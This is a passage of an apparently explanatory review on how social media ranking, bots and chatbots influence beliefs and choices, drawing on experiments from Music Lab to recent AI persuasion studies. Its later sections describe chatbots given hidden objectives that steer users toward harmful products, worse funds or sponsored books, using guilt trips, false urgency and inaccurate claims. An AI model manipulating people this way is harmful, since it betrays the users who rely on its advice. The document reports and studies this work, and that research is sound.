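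These effects could be smaller than the harm the platforms do, for two reasons. First, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the study compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with life offline. Second, participants left while their friends stayed. If being the only one absent is unpleasant, as Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest, leaving alone will help less than leaving together. Braghieri and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect when Facebook reached whole colleges at once, but the platform, period and age group were all different.

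Large surveys also tend to find weak links between social media use and poor mental health. Facebook executives often cited work at the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation with depression. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*, describes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. However, correlations are a poor guide to harm and can err in either direction, because unhappiness may lead people to use social media more and many people misjudge how long they spend on it. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, the results differed from those of their experiment in unpredictable directions.

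A small average can also come from a large effect on a few people. These three invented populations would all produce an average improvement of about 0.04 standard deviations after leaving, roughly the Instagram figure:

| Who is affected | Change for them | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.04 | – |
| 5% of users | +0.80 | 0 |
| 10% of users | +0.80 | −0.044 |

The average alone cannot distinguish between the three populations. In the first, the platform is a minor nuisance. In the second, it seriously harms one user in 20. In the third, it harms one in ten and slightly benefits the other nine, so a ban would make most users a little worse off.

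Some evidence suggests that the harm is concentrated in certain groups. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the effect in any other group of men or women. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.062). Evidence conflicts on whether people who were already unhappy benefit more from leaving. They gained more from leaving Facebook in the earlier experiment, but the larger one found no significant difference for either platform.

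The main obstacle to settling this is identifying the people who are seriously harmed, rather than sample size. If 5% of the Instagram participants had been seriously harmed, that would be about 780 people, about 210 of them in the group that stayed away longer. Comparing those 210 with the other 570 would give a standard error of about 0.08, so an effect of 0.80 would be easy to detect. But researchers would have to name the vulnerable group before the experiment, for example teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies, and then find the same large effect in a second sample. They could also have each person leave and return several times in random order, to see whether the same people improve each time.

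An experiment could also keep people on Instagram and change only the posts they see. Meta could take a group like the 223 teenagers in its survey, show a randomly chosen half fewer body-focused posts, and measure how everyone in the group feels some months later. That would help show whether the posts make teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already feel worse seek them out. Outside researchers cannot run this test without Meta's help. Andrew Przybylski, who led the Oxford studies, told the Journal that people talk about Instagram as if it were a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient".

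## How do ranking systems and bots use conformity, outrage and exclusion in groups?

Like counts show people what a group approves of, as well as giving them a way to compare themselves with others. Asch's experiment used a room of confederates to put one person under pressure from a majority. On a platform, the like count beside almost every post can create similar pressure, and the platform decides which posts people see first. Outsiders can raise these counts with bots, which are automated accounts that often pose as people.

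### Popularity that feeds on itself

Suppose two equally good posts start with one vote each, and every new voter picks a post with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. The first new vote is equally likely to go to either post. Whichever post gets it then has two of the three votes and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one.

The chance that a particular post wins both of the first two votes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other post has the same chance, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each post gets one vote. Every possible split remains equally likely as more votes are cast. After 100 votes, there is a 51% chance that one of the posts has at least 75. If voters ignored the counts and chose at random, that chance would be less than one in a million.

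A false vote matters most when it comes early. If a bot gives one of two posts an extra vote at the start, that post's expected final share of the votes rises from 50% to 67%, and its chance of ending up ahead rises to 75%. If each post already has ten genuine votes, the same false vote raises the expected share to only 52%.

Real voters also use their own judgement, which can greatly reduce an early lead. If half of them ignore the counts and pick one of the two posts at random, a post that leads by two votes to one can expect only about 53% of the first 100 votes, and its advantage keeps shrinking. A ranking system can counteract this by putting the leading post where more people will see it. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop in a simulation of police patrols. Software sent officers to the districts with the most recorded crime,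 the officers found more crime there because they were present, and the software used the new records to send them back.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts used a website called Music Lab to offer 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Having eight worlds was a way to study how much of a hit's success comes from luck, which nobody can tell in ordinary life because history happens only once.

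In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of popularity.

Both effects grew stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid. This layout is the study's closest match to a ranked feed, but the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from conformity, because people may also click the top items in a list to save effort.

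### False votes and friends' faces

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of false votes on a real news site similar to Reddit in *Social influence bias* (2013). They followed 101,281 comments over five months and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. They gave each of the other 6,000 or so one false vote, up or down, as soon as it appeared.

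The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, according to MIT News. These comments ended up rated 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect overall. They prompted some people to downvote the comment too, but they prompted more people to upvote it.

The false upvotes worked at least partly by changing users' opinions. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor explains that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that the upvotes had just attracted people who tend to upvote. Users gave a larger share of upvotes than they otherwise would have. False upvotes attracted more votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news, and nobody has established why.

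Social influence can correct a misleading popularity ranking as well as reinforce it. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that if enough people resist a popular but inferior option, their choices give others a reason to resist it too, until the better option takes the lead. Salganik and Watts (2008) found something similar in a later Music Lab experiment, when they reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Many songs kept their false rank, but the best ones gradually recovered, so buying votes can be more effective for promoting a mediocre product than for holding back an excellent one.

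*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested whether signs of what others are doing can change an action that takes more effort than voting on a comment or song. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a banner that encouraged them to vote and had a button for announcing that they had voted. The banner also showed pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 others saw the banner without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no banner.

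The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The banner with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the banner without them had no measurable effect. The researchers estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, including votes by close friends of the people who saw it. More distant Facebook friends had no detectable influence on whether anyone voted.

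The direct effect is small and uncertain, with a margin of error of about 0.33 points either way. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found an increase of 0.24 points, which was statistically significant only after they adjusted for who had voted in 2010. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes.

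An open reminder to vote, shown to nearly everyone, is hardly manipulation. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has pointed out that a company could instead show the reminder only to supporters of the party it favoured. The people who saw it would have no way of knowing that others had not. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to a million supporters would produce about 3,900 extra votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

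### Emotion and outrage

Facebook also tested whether it could change the mood of what people wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a chance of between 10% and 90% of being hidden. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random.

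When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. None of the changes exceeded 0.02 standard deviations, and the study detected them only because it was so large. It measured only the words people used, so they may have matched the tone of their feeds without feeling any different.

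The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their comparison group. A company that wants people to post therefore has a reason to show them emotional material, whether or not it cares about their mood.

The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. The researchers treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the work might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow US rules on research with human subjects.

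Outrage has attracted more concern than sadness because people angry about a moral wrong often want to punish someone. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted.

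The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. People in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, also responded less to feedback and seemed to follow their group's norm instead. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter found that feedback caused outrage, which the tweets alone cannot prove.

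Molly Crockett, the study's senior author, calls the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in the British Psychological Society's article on the study. The study doesn't go that far, because it measured approval from other users, and people praised one another for being angry long before anyone ranked posts. To support Crockett's claim, researchers would have to show that ranking increases outrage beyond what approval alone produces.

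Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that readers overestimate how outraged the people posting are, and so believe that whole groups are more hostile and extreme than they are. Someone who then conforms to the group may be following an opinion that few of its members hold.

### What happens when researchers change the feed?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranking selected more posts that expressed anger or attacked the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall but did not prefer the political posts it chose, which is direct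 evidence that ranking for engagement can favor posts that people would not choose on reflection.

The researchers also ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users fewer posts that challenged their views. Stated preferences are therefore not an ideal basis for ranking either. The study recorded reactions to individual posts, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes users' attitudes over time.

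In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. During the 2024 US election campaign, volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved those posts up for some people and down for others.

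After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. This is a small change, but the researchers estimate that the American average normally takes about three years to move that far. The experiment changed only the position of hostile posts, so it is the clearest evidence that such posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that the change would last or keep growing.

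X's own algorithm changes many things at once. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the study could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

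| Outcome | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | no significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no significant change | no significant change |

The figures are in standard deviations. For example, people who turned the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

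The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, whose share fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. It also led people to follow more conservative activists. This helps to explain why turning it off made so little difference, because people's chronological feeds would still be filled with posts from the accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in how they react.

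The study does not show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The posts it chose had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is what ranking for engagement would produce, but the owner's preferences could also have influenced it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment which found that Twitter's personalised feed was already amplifying right-wing parties more than left-wing ones before Elon Musk bought the company.

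Several large experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election contrast with these results. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

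These studies are good evidence that a few months of a different feed will not transform people's politics, but weaker evidence that ranking has never had any effect. Like the people on X who turned the algorithm off, the participants already followed accounts that years of ranking had helped them find. Switching to a chronological feed also changed far more than the number of hostile posts. Meta's default ranking was also unusual during the study. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the company had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced unreliable news.

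Experiments like these may also miss effects on whole groups. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out that people in a comparison group still respond to what people in the treated group do. If ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, all their followers will see those posts whichever feed they have, and giving a few thousand people a chronological feed would not undo that.

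### Exclusion

Likes and votes reward people for fitting in, and social exclusion punishes people who don't or who are just unlucky. The standard laboratory test of exclusion is Cyberball, an online game of catch. Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000) introduced it in a study whose participants believed they were playing with other people, although software controlled the throws. After a few turns, some participants stopped receiving the ball. They felt worse and had less sense of belonging than those who kept receiving it.

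Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies and found that exclusion had an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations. That is more than ten times the effect of X's algorithm on political views, but the two are hard to compare because the Cyberball studies usually asked people how they felt immediately after other players had visibly ignored them. The feeling often fades quickly, whereas exclusion by real friends may last much longer. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) found similar distress even in people who knew they were playing with a computer.

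Excluded people may try to win acceptance or turn on others. In the 2000 study by Williams and his colleagues, people who had been left out were more likely to agree with a new group's wrong answers. Twenge and colleagues (2001) found that people who believed others had rejected them were more aggressive, for instance giving a stranger louder blasts of noise. Hales and Williams (2018) found that exclusion made people more open to joining a group with extreme methods. A hostile community might appeal to excluded people because it offers company and someone to blame.

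Recommender systems can introduce people to such communities. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2020, 64% of people who joined extremist groups on the platform did so because of its recommendation tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found a similar group anyway, or whether they had felt excluded before joining.

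Evidence from YouTube suggests that the people most at risk from extremist videos are often already looking for them. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of American adults and found that most views of extremist channels came from people who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, and YouTube seldom recommended such videos to people who weren't already watching similar ones. The data came from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations to reduce harmful content, so they provide little evidence about earlier years.

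Software can also directly make people feel excluded. Wolf and colleagues (2015) asked people to write a short profile for what looked like a new social network, then used a script to control how many likes each profile received. People who got very few likes felt excluded. A feed could do the same by accident if it ranks a teenager's posts low. Fewer friends would see and respond to the posts, and the teenager may conclude that their friends have lost interest.

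There is no good public evidence of how often this happens on real platforms. It is also not known whether any recommender has learned to make people feel left out because people who feel left out come back more often, though an engagement objective could reward this and fear of missing out keeps some people on platforms they dislike. Researchers have not shown that a deployed system led a group to shut out a member.

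In published work, researchers have mostly tried to predict open hostility rather than whom a group is about to exclude. Platforms record who messages whom and whose messages go unanswered, which would seem useful for predicting exclusion. Justine Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict from the first few comments whether a polite discussion between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack. The model did better than chance but worse than people. Exclusion could be harder to detect, because often the only sign is that nobody writes.

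### Simulated consensus

Language models make it cheap to fake a majority, because nobody has to be hired to pose as its members. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss social issues with either one chatbot or several. People felt more pressure and moved further towards the chatbots' position when they talked with several. The arguments were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the apparent number of speakers.

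The participants knew that they were talking to machines, and one company could easily run all the agents from the same model. Five copies of a model giving the same answer provide little more evidence than one. An app could therefore use a panel of such "experts" to exploit conformity without lying about who is speaking.

Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's conformity task with three small humanoid robots in place of the human confederates. Adults resisted the robots' wrong answers, but children aged seven to nine often went along with them. Adults may find it easier to resist when they can see the right answer for themselves than when they are discussing a social issue, which may not have one.

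In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in Science, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of AI personas could create false majorities. These personas keep the same identities for months, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with one another. Older bot networks could often be detected because they posted identical messages. The new personas could each write differently, join a community, learn its slang and test which messages its members respond to. People would then see what looked like many independent members of the community reaching the same view.

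The article warns about what is becoming possible and does not measure how many people such a swarm has persuaded. The false upvotes suggest that even one planted opinion can sway strangers, at least when they only have to click. Facebook's voting experiments suggest that strangers have much less influence over what people do offline, since only close friends made a detectable difference to turnout. But a persona that chats with someone for six months may no longer seem like a stranger, and none of these experiments tested that.

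## How far can a chatbot change what people believe, choose or buy?

A chatbot can influence someone in a single conversation, without faking a crowd or building a relationship over months. In studies that gave chatbots a target, such as an opinion, a product or a donation, many people moved towards it. It is harder to tell whether they moved because of a good argument or because the chatbot exploited a weakness.

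### Advisers with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for a set of invented problems. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one that suited the person described and three that were harmful in some way. In the shopping problems, for instance, one product was suspiciously cheap and might not exist, and another had a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

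All the advisers ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral adviser was told to help the user. The manipulative adviser was told it would earn 100 points for moving the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and nothing for the best one. A third adviser was given the same scoring plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. Participants rated the options, talked with their adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

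| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

For the first row, the paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the manipulative one. Those figures would reduce the gap from 33.1 percentage points to 26.5, which is still large.

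The list of tactics made almost no difference to these shares, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This slightly overstates the result, because the plain manipulative adviser was also instructed to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities linked to their personality. All the advisers had the participant's scores from a short personality test. Still, anyone who can write a page of instructions could set up such an adviser.

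Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, but some participants mentioned them in their comments. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those with the plain manipulative adviser mentioned them, compared with 28.9% of those whose adviser had the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% did in either group.

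These advisers hid their aim and steered people against their stated needs, which is manipulation by nearly any definition. The size of the effect is less certain. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. The study also had no group that decided without an adviser, so part of the gap may come from the neutral adviser helping people.

### Sponsored books and bad funds

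In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants had something to gain or lose. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

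Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time. Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
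|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, so most of the increase came from what the chatbot wrote. ProMarket describes a different shopping experiment, in which a chatbot was steering people towards more expensive goods. The chatbot asked someone who wanted a black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium".

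The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Hiding the persuasion did reduce its influence, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search page. A company that hid the persuasion would therefore lose some sales but run a lower risk of customers noticing.

Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But roughly two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar from the start, so most cared little which book they had. Ending up with a different book therefore did them little harm, and a chatbot might be less able to redirect someone who strongly wanted a particular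 book.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a provably wrong answer. Participants in an online experiment put money regularly into a fund and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider charged a fee on every payment and took a percentage of the final value. If x is the payment, β the fee on it and α the final percentage, the investor ends up with

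(x − β)(1 − α) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so only the first two terms matter. Suppose provider A charges €1 per payment and 5% at the end, while B charges €5 and 1%. For someone who pays in €50 each time, those terms come to 49 × 0.95 = 46.55 with A and 45 × 0.99 = 44.55 with B, so A leaves this person with more money whether the market rises or falls. For someone who pays in €200 each time, B always leaves more.

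A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. One that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. The chatbot's influence was no weaker in another version, where it supposedly belonged to the investor's bank, which had a disclosed financial interest in the choice. Human amateurs working for a commission shifted choices in the same directions but by less, and professional financial advisers also had less influence than the chatbot.

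No sound argument could favour the worse fund, so the chatbot's success depended on people finding it hard to compare fees. Disclosure did not solve this problem, because an investor who knows that a bank has an interest still has to work out whether its advice is wrong.

### Matching the message to the person

Advertisers have long hoped to sell more by adapting a message to the customer's personality. They might show an outgoing person an ad with a phone at a crowded party, and a quiet person an ad with the same phone beside a book. A system that does this must estimate each person's traits, which it can do from their past behaviour online.

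The best-known early claim comes from Matz and colleagues (2017), whose Facebook adverts reached more than 3.5 million people. Adverts that matched a person's extraversion or openness to new experiences drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that did not. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* calls the experiment an "impressive hint" of what third parties could do with such knowledge.

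Eckles and colleagues (2018) objected that Facebook's software shows each advert to the members of an audience it expects are most likely to respond, rather than to a random selection. Two equally persuasive adverts could therefore get different results if the software found keener shoppers for one of them. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their findings, but only a properly randomised comparison could rule it out.

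Survey experiments can control who sees which message, but they usually measure participants' answers rather than actual purchases. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues tested adverts written by AI. One advert for an iPhone was written to appeal to extraverts. Participants were willing to pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. They also rated adverts that suited their personality as more effective.

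*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used ratings. In each of its four studies, between 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten political adverts. The paper defends this method by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Telling people that they are being targeted may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that adverts matched to people's openness were still more persuasive than mismatched ones even when people were warned. A picture of a party in a phone advert doesn't help anyone judge whether the phone is worth the money, so this kind of matching is closer to exploiting a weakness than to giving an argument. It can also be harmless, such as when a shop shows hikers a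 picture of a mountain.

### Personal details or more facts?

A chatbot can adapt its arguments as well as its style. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

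GPT-4 with these personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent without them, increasing the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with the other side by 81%. For example, if 30% of people reached a certain level of agreement after debating a human without the details, about 44% would reach it after debating GPT-4 with them. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more or less persuasive than a human, and having them did not measurably help human debaters. About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 realised that their opponent was an AI.

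The paper originally reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but the margin of error runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to establish how much of GPT-4's advantage came from the personal details.

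*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger sample, 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to the effect, and no version of it added more than one point.

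Two other methods worked better. One was to train a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights, but less for the leading commercial ones. The other method was to tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

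Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than a source of persuasion, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

The two studies are compatible. The margin of error in the debates is wide enough to include a very small benefit from personal details. The headline result of the debates also compares GPT-4 with people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with and without personal information.

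The format may also affect how much personal information helps. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so knowing its opponent could help it choose which arguments to use. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation is likely to mention something that appeals to almost anyone, even without knowing them. Neither study tested what a company could do with years of someone's searches, purchases and private messages.

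### Why do more claims persuade?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 best persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. They helped to choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. These debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

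The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of extra claims, but they cannot separate them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The first two are persuasion by argument, as long as the claims are true. The third is a weakness that a chatbot could exploit by adding irrelevant or repetitive claims. An experiment that added such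 claims would help to show how much this weakness contributes to the effect.

People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Few people can check 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. A chatbot's political argument can therefore become deceptive even when its side is disclosed.

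Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. All these contests used typed chat, which favours a fast writer. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also easier than setting up a monthly payment.

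### Do manipulative tactics work better?

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics add to a chatbot's influence. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or compared two invented food supplements. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in both cases. It was instructed to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. A comparison group read cards with arguments for one side.

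In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or pressure to conform. The second model had not been asked to use such tactics, but 8.8% of its replies contained at least one. The two models still changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards did.

Results differed by subject. Both models had their strongest effects on investments. There, the manipulative instructions were better at strengthening existing views, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake a real bonus. On supplements, only the model with manipulative instructions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards. The second model was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious and repetitive about health.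 Results from India also usually differed from those in the other two countries.

Conversations were less likely to succeed when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to succeed when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Participants rated how objective and helpful the model seemed, but these ratings do not show whether they noticed the tactics.

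This study and the one by Sabour and colleagues both suggest that the goal a company gives a chatbot often matters more than a list of tricks. A chatbot could therefore pass a test that only counts guilt trips and threats, yet steer people just as effectively by choosing which facts to mention. Because all participants in the DeepMind study saw one-sided material, either a persuasive fact or a manipulative tactic could have changed their minds. The study is better evidence of the chatbot's total influence than of how much of it was manipulation.

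### Outside the laboratory

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from online survey sites. In ordinary life, few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot that disagreed with them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, fact-filled conversations persuade people best but may also be the hardest to get people to have. A campaign with a very persuasive chatbot could still reach mainly people who enjoy political arguments.

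Most of the measurements also came straight after the conversation. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the contest with human experts again after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for good, although a chatbot that people consult every day could renew its effect. Users who have grown attached to a chatbot may also trust it more than these participants trusted an unfamiliar one.

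Persuasion's tendency to fade protects people less when they decide quickly. A voter persuaded in March can change their mind before voting in November, but a customer has already paid. Someone who picks the worse of two funds after a short chat might pay its fees for 30 years. People also start conversations with shopping and financial assistants because they want help, so companies do not have to win their attention.

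## How do companion chatbots keep people talking, and with what effect?

The chatbots in the previous section promoted a book, a fund or an opinion. A companion chatbot mostly promotes further conversation with itself, so the company behind it can lose money whenever a user decides to leave. Users often say that they are leaving, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

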